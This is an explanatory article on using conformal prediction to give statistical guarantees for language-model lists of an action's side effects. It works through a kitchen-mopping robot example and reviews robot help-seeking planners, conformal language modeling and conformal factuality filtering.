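# Can conformal prediction guarantee that a model's list of side effects is complete?

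## What would it mean to guarantee a list of side effects?

A side effect is a change that an action causes and that is not part of the task's goal. Before a robot or software agent acts, its operators can ask a language model to list the planned action's side effects, so that a person or another program can cancel the action if any of them are unwelcome. The list's value depends on how complete it is, because a reviewer who relies on it won't object to an effect it leaves out.

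Conformal prediction is a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues began developing in the late 1990s. It uses past cases with known answers to set a threshold, so that sets of predictions contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses. Because it works with any predictive model, however poor, it is a natural candidate for quantifying how complete a list is. As of October 2026, no published study appears to calibrate lists of side effects directly. The theory is solid for other kinds of prediction, and its application to side effects is an inference from them.

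### A robot mops a kitchen floor

A household robot mops a kitchen floor to clean it. Annotators watch and write down five other changes: the floor is slippery, the rug is wet, the chairs have moved, the pet's water bowl is out of place, and an electric cable is wet. These five form the reference list, which contains the side effects that annotators, a simulator or later observation have recorded for an action, and which serves as the truth. The generated list contains the side effects that the language model named before the robot started. Suppose it had four entries: slippery floor, wet rug, moved chairs and smell of detergent.

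Recall is the share of the effects on the reference list that also appear on the generated list. Here it is three out of five, or 0.6, and the miss rate (one minus recall) is 0.4. Precision is the share of the generated list that appears on the reference list, here three out of four. Either number is easy to raise alone. A list of 400 conceivable changes might contain all five effects, for a recall of 1 but a precision of 5 in 400. A list with the single entry "slippery floor" has perfect precision and a recall of 0.2. Recall matters more for a safety check, since missing a wet cable is worse than including a needless line about detergent, but if precision is too low, the list is of no use to its reader. Both measures require a rule for deciding when two descriptions match, for example whether "damp mat" counts as "wet rug".

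Nobody can compute the recall of the generated list before the robot mops, because the reference list does not exist yet. A guarantee would have to be a statement about recall, or a similar measure, that holds in advance.

### Complete relative to what?

Classical planning programs took their knowledge of consequences from effect axioms, which are handwritten rules such as "if the robot mops an area, that area is wet afterwards." The author first chooses which facts to describe, such as the wetness of each part of the floor and the position of each chair, and then writes down which of them each action changes. The planner assumes that all other facts stay the same. (Stating this assumption properly turned out to be hard, a difficulty known as the frame problem.) Someone can check that such a description is complete. If it has twenty yes-or-no facts, the author can go through all twenty and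 decide whether mopping can change each one. But the result is complete only over those twenty facts. If none of them concerns the cable, no axiom can mention a wet cable, and the planner will derive, correctly by its own rules, that mopping leaves everything else alone. Adding a fact about the cable fixes that gap, but the author may have missed other objects too.

A language model can write an open-ended list of side effects without a vocabulary of facts chosen beforehand. It may name the wet cable even though nobody who built the robot thought about cables, which is the reason for using it. But there is no longer a fixed set of twenty facts to check. The same change can be described in many ways, and its consequences continue: the wet cable trips a fuse, the fuse cuts off the freezer, and the food thaws. The list therefore has no definite end. On its own, it lacks even the relative completeness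 of the axioms, so it has to be judged against an outside standard, such as the reference list. For a new action, the reference list comes too late to support a claim made in advance. Such a claim has to rest on earlier actions for which both the model's output and the true effects are on record. Conformal prediction makes this inference from past cases to the next one precise.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

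Basic conformal prediction handles questions with one right answer, so we first need to simplify the kitchen example. Suppose that for each task, the annotators mark the one effect on the reference list that they would most have wanted to know about beforehand, and that all candidate effects come from a fixed set. The method then returns a subset of these candidates that should contain the marked effect.

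The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues described in 2002. It uses separate data to build the model and to set the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) also describes the older "full" version, which refits the model once for every candidate answer. That is not feasible with a language model. The split version has four steps.

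1. Fix a score s(x, y), a number that measures how poorly candidate y fits case x by the model's own lights. For a classifier, one minus the probability that the model gives to y is a common choice.
2. Collect a calibration set of n past cases with known right answers that played no part in building the model or the score. For each case i, compute the score of the right answer, Sᵢ = s(xᵢ, yᵢ). The scores of wrong answers play no role here.
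3. Choose an error rate α. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case x, return the set C(x) of all candidates y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The model rates the plausibility of every effect on the menu between 0 and 1, and the ratings need not add up to one. An effect's score is one minus its rating. The robot's owner has nine earlier tasks with one marked effect each, and the scores of those effects, in ascending order, are: 0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.31, 0.44, 0.58, 0.71, 0.93. The model had rated the last of these effects at only 0.07. The owner accepts an error rate of α = 0.2. Since (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.71. The model produces the following scores for the kitchen floor.

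| Candidate effect | Score | On the reference list | In the set (score ≤ 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| Wet rug | 0.22 | yes | yes |
| Moved chairs | 0.35 | yes | yes |
| Smell of detergent | 0.52 | no | yes |
| Wet cable | 0.78 | yes | no |
| Pet's water bowl removed | 0.95 | yes | no |

The set is the four-entry list from before. If the annotators marked the wet rug as the right answer, the method has succeeded on this case, even though the list omits the cable and the water bowl and its recall is 0.6. If they marked the cable, the method has failed, which 80% coverage allows in two cases out of ten on average. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the one right answer, not recall, so 80% coverage does not mean that the list contains 80% of the side effects.

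The same procedure can be expressed with p-values, as in hypothesis testing. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) defines a candidate's p-value as the number of calibration scores at least as high as its own, plus one, divided by n+1. The set contains every candidate whose p-value exceeds α, which is 0.2 here. Four of the nine calibration scores are at least as high as the moved chairs' score of 0.35, so the chairs have a p-value of 5/10 and stay in the set. Only one calibration score (0.93) is at least as high as the wet cable's score, so the cable has a p-value of 2/10, which does not exceed 0.2, and is left out.

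### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem is short. If the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable (roughly, if their order carries no information), then

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α,

where Xₙ₊₁ is the new case and Yₙ₊₁ its right answer. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, attributes this version to the 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, and calls it "almost obvious". Once one thinks in ranks, it is.

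The score of the new case's right answer and the nine calibration scores make ten scores, and we assume for now that no two are equal. If their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 10 (the largest). The set includes the right answer if the new score is at or below the threshold, which is the eighth smallest calibration score. If the new score ranks 8 or lower, at most seven calibration scores are below it, so the threshold is above it and the set includes the right answer. If it ranks 9 or 10, at least eight calibration scores are below it, including the threshold, so the set leaves out the right answer. The set therefore includes the right answer for eight of the ten equally likely ranks, a probability of exactly 0.8.

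The same argument works for any n and α. With k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, the set includes the right answer when its score has rank k or lower among the n+1 scores. This has probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α, and ties can only raise it. Without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1), so it is not much higher than the user requested.

The n+1 in the formula keeps coverage from falling below the target. Suppose the owner had only eight past tasks and used the 80th percentile of their scores, which is the seventh smallest (0.8 × 8 = 6.4, rounded up). Coverage would be 7/9, about 78%, which is short of the 80% target. The correct formula gives the eighth smallest (0.8 × 9 = 7.2, rounded up) and a coverage of 8/9. With nine cases and a 95% target, the formula gives the tenth smallest score, which doesn't exist. The threshold is then infinite by convention,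 and the set contains the whole menu, so the guarantee holds but is useless. A finite threshold requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 past cases for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%.

The proof of the guarantee does not depend on the model being any good. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) considers a score that is pure random noise. The guarantee still holds, and the set is a random sample of the possible answers, just large enough to contain the right one at the chosen rate. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bad score can also make the set the entire space of answers, so that the guarantee is vacuously true. Conformal prediction measures how far down the model's own ranking one has to go to include the right answer often enough, which is a long way for a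 weak model, but it does not improve the model's knowledge of kitchens.

The proof requires the new score to be produced in the same way as the old ones. A model that has trained on the calibration cases will usually fit them better than it fits a new case, so the calibration scores, and the threshold set from them, come out too low. Subtler leaks have the same effect. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an exercise in which someone tries two trained models on the calibration set and keeps the one with the lower error. The reader has to explain why coverage is then no longer certain to reach 1−α. The same problem would arise if an operator tried several prompts for listing side effects and kept the one that did best on the calibration tasks. The operator can easily avoid this by choosing the prompt on other tasks before calibrating.

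### What exchangeability requires

The cases Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁ are exchangeable if their joint probability distribution stays the same under every reordering. For the robot's owner, each case is a task together with its marked effect. Suppose the ten records are written on undated cards and shuffled. The assumption holds if a statistician who knows everything about how the tasks came about can do no better than chance at picking out the newest card.

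Independent draws from one fixed distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption of most statistics) are exchangeable, and so are cards drawn from a finite box without putting them back. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d. because it allows the cases to depend on one another, as long as the dependence is symmetric. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a small example with two yes-or-no outcomes. Yes-no and no-yes each have probability 3/8, while yes-yes and no-no each have probability 1/8. Swapping the two outcomes leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the outcomes are exchangeable. But they are not independent, because a yes on the first lowers the chance of a yes on the second from 1/2 to 1/4.

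The theorem requires whole tasks to be exchangeable with each other, but not the side effects within a task. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that when language models produce several answers to a question, only the sequences of answers, one per question, have to be exchangeable, not the answers within a sequence or the words within an answer. In the kitchen example, the theorem still holds if a wet floor makes a wet rug far more likely, or if the model writes its list so that each entry depends on the one before. Exchangeability between tasks is still a demanding condition for a machine whose own actions can alter the tasks it meets next.

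### On average, or for the threshold at hand

The probability in the theorem is taken over the draw of the calibration set as well as the new task, as Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues stress. This is called a marginal guarantee, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets and new cases, not for each kind of task or effect. If a thousand households had the same robot, and each collected nine tasks of its own and computed its own threshold, the sets would contain the marked effect 80% of the time on average across households. But each household keeps using its own threshold. One that happened to record nine easy tasks would get a low threshold, and its sets would miss the marked effect too often until somebody recalibrated.

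Coverage can vary widely between households. If the cases are independent and no scores are tied, the long-run coverage of a threshold set from n calibration cases exactly follows a Beta distribution (a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1) with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1), provided that the first is a whole number. This again follows from ranks, because the k-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers has this distribution when k = (1−α)(n+1). With nine cases and α = 0.2, the parameters are 8 and 2. The mean is 0.8, as the theorem requires, but the standard deviation is 0.12. The probability that coverage is below x is 9x⁸ − 8x⁹, so about 44% of households end up below the 80% they aimed at, 20% end up below 70%, and 7% end up below 60%.

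The spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of calibration cases, n, grows. For α = 0.1 and a thousand calibration cases, *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) puts about 96% of the coverage distribution between 0.88 and 0.92. Campos and colleagues also call a thousand cases reasonable for most purposes. That many cases are harder to collect for side effects than for labelled photographs, because someone has to carry out or simulate an action for each case and then inspect its consequences.

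Engineers face the same problem when data is hard to obtain. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) study fast learned models that approximate physical simulations, such as simulations of the load on an aircraft. Users want an error estimate for each region of the surface, but some regions have very few simulated points. The paper argues that the marginal guarantee is much less relevant in such cases, because a single predictor's coverage can be well below the average, and proposes a guarantee for the single predictor instead.

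For this kind of guarantee, the user picks a tolerated error rate α and a number δ, and requires that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold has a true error rate of at most α. Vovk shows that standard split conformal prediction can meet this requirement if it is run at an error rate lower than α by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of calibration cases. For α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this means running it at an error rate of about 0.16 with a thousand cases and about 0.08 with a hundred. With nine cases, the correction is larger than α, so this approach fails.

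Vovk remarks that this recipe is somewhat crude, but nine cases are too few even with the exact calculation. The most cautious finite threshold the owner can set is the largest of the nine scores, 0.93. Its coverage falls below 80% with probability 0.8⁹, about 13%, which is more than the 5% that δ allows. The owner needs at least fourteen cases, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 4.4%, and with exactly fourteen the threshold must still be the largest score. In the kitchen, a threshold of 0.93 would add the wet cable to the list but still leave out the water bowl.

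The two-parameter guarantee is stronger than the marginal one, but it requires independent draws from one distribution, whereas the marginal one requires only exchangeable cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the calibration scores must approach the true distribution of scores as their number grows, and with exchangeable cases they need not do so. In an extreme example, a maker randomly assigns a robot to either a tidy home or a cluttered one, where it stays permanently. Its tasks are exchangeable, and the marginal theorem holds when averaged over both kinds of home, but a thousand tasks from the tidy home contain no information about the cluttered one. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023), which extended conformal methods to free text, uses the two-parameter form and therefore assumes independent prompts.

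## What do robots that ask for help guarantee?

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced conformal prediction to language-model planning with a planner called KnowNo. KnowNo chooses a robot's next step rather than predicting side effects, and it asks a person when the choice is unclear. For example, if a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, the robot should ask which one the user means, especially since the metal one could start a fire.

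### From an instruction to a set of options

In the single-step version, the language model reads a short text containing the names of the objects in view, the user's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. It then writes four different next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five, and asks the model to answer with the letter of the correct one. The model's probabilities for the five letters, rescaled to add up to one, show how strongly it favours each option.

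Scoring letters instead of whole sentences matters because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length, so a long correct plan can score lower than a short wrong one. Ren and colleagues tested this in simulation with instructions that were vague about numbers, such as "a few blocks". When they scored whole sentences, the robot asked for help every time and the average set held about four of the five options. With letters, it asked 79% of the time and the average set held about two.

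The rest of the method is split conformal prediction, where an option's score is one minus the probability the model gives its letter. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.30 to the metal one, the set includes both and the robot asks for help. If the model gives 0.85 to the plastic bowl, no other option can reach 0.2, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

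When the robot asks for help, the person picks the right option from the set, or stops the robot if that option is missing. The robot therefore fails only when the set lacks the right option, so the coverage guarantee becomes a guarantee about completed tasks. At a target of 85%, the robot does the right thing in at least 85% of new cases drawn from the same distribution.

Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and used the two-parameter form of the guarantee with δ = 0.01. For an 85% target, this means setting the threshold as if the target were about 89%. Labelling took about an hour and a half, or about 13 seconds per scenario, because the labeller only had to pick a letter. Writing a reference list of side effects would take much longer.

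### How well it worked

The hardware tests used PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023. In the single-step test, a mobile robot fetched, stored or threw away items in an office kitchen. In the other, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's tastes, which took several steps. (For this version, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences of steps.)

| Test | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
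|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | never |
| Sorting, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | never |

The plans met their targets in both tests, but in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because its arm carried out the chosen action correctly only about 86% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes the robot can execute it.

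The robots also asked for help often, with at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards the last two letters whatever they stood for, the share of right plans stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%. The theorem holds whatever the quality of the model, and here the person made up for the weaker model by helping more often.

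### What planners of 2025 and 2026 added

These figures are three years old, and newer planners ask for help less often or guarantee more. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained a small model, Gemma3-1B, with a penalty for sets that contain the right action together with others. In a simulated grid world with a fixed menu of six actions and a 95% target, the penalty reduced requests for help from 12.7% of steps with ordinary fine-tuning to 9.7%. Without any fine-tuning, the model had to ask at every step.

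Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can execute any plan. Their system samples ten possible motions, uses a learned simulator to predict where each would lead, and describes the predicted outcomes in words. A vision-language model then picks the description that fits the instruction, or "none of the above". If the prediction set contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements by hand and learns from the correction. This is closer to listing side effects, because the options are now predicted outcomes. But the theorem assumes that the descriptions match what would happen, and that is what is in doubt for a list of side effects.

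A third approach doesn't use a menu. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) worked with models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The model acts until a learned estimate of its error exceeds a threshold, when an expert takes over. They set the threshold by running whole tasks and counting failures, so the guarantee covers the execution as well as the plan. In simulation, the robots reached the target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task suite, and missed it in the other (78.9% against 80%). The expert was another trained program that could supply an action whenever the robot asked.

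All of these systems rely on somebody who knows the right action. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo's use of set size as a statistical rule for seeking help. That rule makes sense when only one option can be right, because a second option in the set is then a sign of doubt. But an action can have several side effects, so a set of five may only mean that mopping changes five things.

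### One right option or many

The basic version of KnowNo assumes that exactly one of the five options is right. Ren and colleagues extend it to cases with several acceptable options, but the extended version guarantees only that the set contains at least one of them. In one kitchen scenario, the user asks for something to drink, and a bottled tea, a RedBull and a Pepsi are all acceptable. The set contained only the tea, which is a success because the user wanted one drink. But a set that contained only one of a drug's three side effects would have a recall of one third.

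Yuan and colleagues changed the score so that, at the chosen rate, the set contains all acceptable options. They gave each calibration case the score of its worst-scoring acceptable option. For the mopped floor, that would be the water bowl's score of 0.95, whichever effect the annotators had marked as most important. Their planner comes closest of those described here to guaranteeing completeness, although its ambiguous tasks had only two acceptable outcomes, such as the left bin and the right bin.

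Another obstacle is that KnowNo's probabilities must add up to one, unlike the plausibility ratings in the kitchen example. With that example's threshold of 0.71, the list includes only effects with a probability of at least 0.29, and at most three effects can reach that. Even if the model correctly ranked the five true effects highest, the list would omit at least two of them.

A lower threshold would help if the model divided its probability evenly among the correct options, but current models don't. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three "decision models", which return probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. One question was whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. Answering it requires two passages, one with each player's date of birth, but all three models gave Rubin's passage more than 90% of the probability and Sharapova's less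 than 10%. Across three datasets, the average gap between the most and least probable correct options was 55 to 74 percentage points. Even five identical copies of one correct option received unequal probabilities, so a low probability may have nothing to do with an option's content.

Munot then looked for the single threshold that most often selected exactly the correct options. Even the best threshold, chosen using the correct answers, did so for only 34% to 64% of the lists, depending on the model and dataset. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option means the scores no longer have to add up to a fixed total, but it gave worse results in eight of the nine combinations. This test is stricter than a list of side effects needs, because a reviewer can tolerate some false entries. A conformal threshold would also remain valid with such scores, but it would have to be low enough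 to include the neglected effects, and it would then include many effects that never happen.

On the evidence so far, letting the model decide when its list is finished is no safer. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) covers questions with several correct options, and in one of its procedures a model keeps selecting options until it picks "none of the above". Three small open models had precision between 67% and 83% but recall of only 55% to 70%, so most of what they selected was right, but they stopped too early. Larger models from 2026 may do better.

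### The option "not listed here"

KnowNo adds a fifth option to the model's four suggestions, "an option not listed here", which is the right answer when all four are bad. If that option is in the prediction set and the robot asks for help, a person supplies the missing action. The guarantee therefore holds even when the model hasn't thought of the right plan, as long as it gives enough probability to the fifth option.

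This works because the person knows the missing answer. A user who wanted the Coke in the top drawer can say so, even if the robot never proposed it. Ren and colleagues expect future calibration data to come from users telling the robot what they meant.

A user can tell the robot what they meant, but they may not know an action's side effects. The owner of the mopping robot may not know that a cable runs along the floor behind the cupboard, and then asking them won't reveal it. Suppose the robot adds "a side effect not listed here" to its four-entry list. The entry is correct, because the list omits the wet cable and the water bowl. But it would be correct for almost any action, so the robot could always include it and nearly always be right. The owner would know no more than before, and the recall of the named effects would still be 0.6.

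Mistakes are also harder to notice in a list of side effects. A KnowNo user who is shown a set without the option they intended can see that something is wrong and stop the robot, but someone who reads a list without the wet cable can't tell from the list that anything is missing.

Models also may not reliably detect that the right answer is missing. When Munot gave the decision models lists with no correct option, two of the three answered every time, with an average top probability between 0.49 and 0.87.

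### Objects in the text, and people who answer correctly

Ren and colleagues say the main limitation of their guarantee is that it assumes the relevant objects are described in text and the robot successfully carries out the chosen action. Their experiments made the first assumption easier to meet. Each kitchen scene had three objects on the counter, drawn from a list of eighteen. In the sorting test, the object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so the researchers avoided putting such items in the same scene.

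To choose a plan, a model mostly needs a description of the things the user is talking about, but to predict side effects it needs one that covers everything the action might touch, including things the user has forgotten or never noticed. If the description of the kitchen doesn't mention the cable, the model can only guess that there is one.

The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly when asked. In the kitchen test, the robot asked in 67% of the trials. If people gave a wrong answer to one question in twenty, the guaranteed 85% would fall to about 82%. That loss is modest, but the robot was asking users about their own wishes. Nobody appears to have measured how often people can name a side effect that a model has left out, and their error rate on that task could be far higher than one in twenty.

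Failed execution matters more for side effects than for plans. When KnowNo's robot drops a bowl, the trial counts as a failed task with a correct plan. But the broken bowl is a side effect and belongs on the reference list. A model that describes only what happens when the action goes as planned will leave it out.

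## How can a guarantee apply to free text that cannot be enumerated?

Split conformal prediction has to score every candidate answer, which is easy for a fixed list of six side effects but impractical for free text. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can write about 10⁹⁴ different strings of twenty pieces, and many of them mean the same thing. KnowNo avoids this problem by having the model write a short list of candidate answers.

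Conformal Language Modeling, a method from Quach and colleagues, samples responses from the model one at a time and calibrates the rule for when to stop. It therefore only has to score the texts the model wrote, not every possible text.

### Sampling until the set is good enough

The method needs a test of whether a response is acceptable, called an admission function in the paper. For side effects, the test could be whether the response matches an effect on the reference list. The operator applies this test only during calibration, when the right answers are known.

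1. Draw a response from the model.
2. Discard the response if its estimated quality is too low, or if it is too similar to one already in the set.
3. Otherwise, add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the whole set.
4. Stop if this score reaches a threshold or the budget of draws runs out. Otherwise, draw again.

The method uses separate thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping. In their experiments, Quach and colleagues estimated quality by the probability the model gave to the response, adjusted for length, and measured similarity by the overlap in wording. They tried several confidence scores for the set, including the number of responses drawn, the highest quality in the set and the sum of the qualities.

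Suppose each response independently has a 0.3 chance of being acceptable. The chance that k responses are all unacceptable is 0.7ᵏ, which first drops below 0.1 at k = 7, so the program could stop after seven draws and have at least 90% coverage. In practice, the chance that a response is acceptable is unknown and varies from prompt to prompt. The program instead uses the model's own scores to decide when to stop, and the calibration cases to determine how high the stopping threshold must be.

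### Choosing three thresholds at once

Split conformal prediction has one threshold, and raising it can only make the set larger, so the operator can find the right value from the sorted scores. Three thresholds interact, so changing one can have opposite effects. A stricter quality filter might remove the only good response, or it might make the program keep drawing until it gets a better one.

Quach and colleagues chose the thresholds with the framework from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). It starts from a list of possible settings, each a combination of the three thresholds. The null hypothesis for each setting is that more than a share ε of new cases would end without an acceptable response. The operator runs the setting on the calibration cases, counts the failures and computes a p-value, the probability of seeing at most that many failures if the true failure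 rate were exactly ε.

For example, with 100 calibration cases, ε = 0.2 and a 5% tolerance for accepting a bad setting, a setting passes if it has at most 13 failures. Thirteen failures give a p-value of 0.047, while fourteen give 0.080. A single setting therefore needs a success rate of at least 87% in calibration to support a claim of 80%.

When many settings are tested, some bad ones can pass by luck. If 1,000 settings all had true failure rates just above 20%, about 47 of them would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% tolerance by the number of settings, so each p-value must be at most 0.00005, which means at most five failures in 100 cases. This correction is safe but rejects many good settings.

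Fixed sequence testing avoids the division. The operator orders the settings from most to least promising before looking at the test cases, then tests each in turn at the full 5% and stops at the first that doesn't pass. The procedure can accept a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%. Quach and colleagues used one part of their calibration data to find and order the settings with the best trade-offs between failures and efficiency, and another part to test them.

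If no setting passes, the method returns nothing. With 95% probability, every accepted setting meets the limit, so the operator can pick any of them, even by reusing the same data to find the one that gives the smallest sets. Reusing calibration data this way would undermine the split method.

The framework can also control several error rates at once. For an object detector, Angelopoulos and colleagues controlled recall, coverage and the accuracy of the detected outlines. In principle, an operator could set minimums for both the recall and the precision of a list of side effects.

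### One acceptable response is enough

If C(X) is the set for a new prompt X, and A(y) = 1 means that response y is acceptable, the guarantee is

P( P(some y in C(X) has A(y) = 1 | calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is the two-parameter form from before, where ε is the tolerated error rate. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibrations produce thresholds for which at least 80% of new sets contain an acceptable response.

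The guarantee requires only one acceptable response in the set, as does KnowNo's version for several acceptable options. If each response names one side effect of mopping, a set that contains only "slippery floor" is a success. When Quach and colleagues choose among the accepted settings, they even penalise draws made after the first acceptable response, because these are wasted on a trivia question. When the task is to list side effects, though, one of those draws might produce the wet cable.

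### Chest X-ray reports

The paper's radiology experiment is closer to a list of side effects than its other two, because a radiology report contains several findings and missing one can be dangerous. Quach and colleagues trained a small model, combining an image encoder with GPT-2 (a language model from 2019), on 176,078 chest X-rays and their reports. A separate program, CheXbert, labelled each report for 14 conditions. A generated report was acceptable only if all 14 labels matched those of the radiologist's report.

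The main test used 15,658 other X-rays, split at random 100 times. Each split used about 1,600 cases to order the settings, 3,100 to test them and 11,000 to measure the results. The budget was 20 draws, and δ was 0.05. The average failure rate often equaled the target and never exceeded it, as the theory predicts.

The targets could be very lenient. The paper's worked examples use ε = 0.7, which by its own definition allows failure in 70% of cases, although one caption gives the figure as 30%. In one example, the confidence score was the sum of the reports' quality scores, and the program stopped once it passed 0.000282. The first two reports scored 0.0000145 and 0.0000198. The third, which was the first acceptable one, scored 0.00536 and took the sum past the threshold. In another example, the X-ray showed an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, and the program stopped after five reports,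 none of them acceptable.

These early results are from 2023, and a current model would probably write much better reports. The design is still instructive because a report counted only if it matched on all 14 conditions. At the chosen rate, at least one report in the set is therefore complete for those conditions.

The same idea could work for side effects. Each response would be a whole list, acceptable only if it contained every effect on the reference list. If one list in the set is complete, merging all the lists also gives a complete list, so the reviewer wouldn't need to know which one was complete. A guarantee that the set contains an acceptable response would therefore also be a guarantee about the merged list's recall.

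However, this requires the model to produce a complete list in a single draw often enough, which is stricter than necessary. Suppose one list names the floor, the rug and the chairs, and another names the cable and the water bowl. Together they include every side effect, a recall of 1, but the calibration would count a failure because neither list is complete. The merged list could also contain many false entries.

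Quach and colleagues added a second step that picks out individual sentences likely to be correct. They calibrated it so that, at a chosen rate, none of the selected sentences is wrong. For the first X-ray, it selected sentences saying that the heart's outline was normal and that there was no acute problem, but not the one about scarring in the lung. For the second, it selected nothing, although two of the five reports had correctly described the enlarged heart and the fluid. A doctor would most want to know about those findings. On a list of side effects, the equivalents are the unusual changes that might make someone cancel the action.

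### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a method that concerns only the truth of individual statements. It splits a single GPT-4 answer into separate claims and gives each one a confidence score. The program then deletes the claims that score below a threshold and merges the rest into a shorter answer. The score that worked best came from generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained the claim.

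Split conformal prediction sets the threshold. For each calibration question, people mark which claims the reference knowledge supports. The question's score is the lowest threshold for which that threshold and any higher one delete every unsupported claim. The operator sorts these scores and uses the usual conformal quantile as the threshold for new questions. For a new, exchangeable question, all the remaining claims are then supported with probability at least 1 − α. The method doesn't need to enumerate all possible texts because it only judges claims the model has already written.

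Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims by hand for 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, only 25% to 30% of GPT-4's answers were free of unsupported claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% but deleted around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share from 78% to 93% and deleted about a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it raised the share by roughly 15 percentage points and deleted about a tenth of the steps.

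Each calibration used only half of the questions, and the measured share of correct answers varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The starting rates are for GPT-4 and would differ for a newer model.

A filter like this can shorten a list considerably. When GPT-4 was asked about "John Estes", it named four people, and the filtered answer kept only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. The filter can even delete everything. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it always satisfies the guarantee, and the theorem requires that the filter be able to return one. If a robot's owner received a blank list of side effects, that would therefore count as a success.

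### Three guarantees for the kitchen floor

This table uses the scores from the mopping example to compare guarantees of one acceptable answer, of only true statements, and of recall. "True" means that the effect is on the reference list, and a higher threshold lets more entries in, as before.

| Threshold | Entry added to the list | At least one true | All true | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | none | no | yes | 0 |
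| 0.10 | slippery floor | yes | yes | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | wet rug | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | moved chairs | yes | yes | 0.6 |
| 0.71 | smell of detergent | yes | no | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | wet cable | yes | no | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | water bowl out of place | yes | no | 1.0 |

The model ranked the smell of detergent, a false entry, above the cable and the water bowl, which are both true. A list with only true entries therefore has to stop before the detergent, which limits its recall to 0.6, while a complete list has to include it. A better ranking would allow a complete list with no false entries, but with this one the owner has to choose between completeness and avoiding false entries.

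Suppose the owner applies Mohri and Hashimoto's filter to the original four-entry list. With a threshold of 0.50, it deletes only the detergent, and recall stays at 0.6. But the threshold depends on past tasks. If the model had confidently named false effects in some of them, the threshold might be 0.30, and the filter would also delete the moved chairs, lowering recall to 0.4. Because the filter only removes entries, no threshold can add the wet cable or raise recall.

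Truth scores can still help a reviewer if nothing is deleted. The sentence selection method of Quach and colleagues highlights the confident sentences and leaves the others in place. Its guarantee and the guarantee of one acceptable response hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2δ. A list of side effects could likewise show well-supported entries in bold and doubtful ones in ordinary type, without reducing recall.

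### Newer methods for generated sets

Most of the successors from 2025 and 2026 still guarantee one acceptable answer, but they waste fewer draws or handle difficult cases better. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the number of draws directly. Its method, Generative Prediction Sets, trains a small predictor to estimate from the prompt how many draws the model will need, and conformal prediction adds a safety margin. If the total exceeds the allowed number of draws, the method returns no answer for that prompt.

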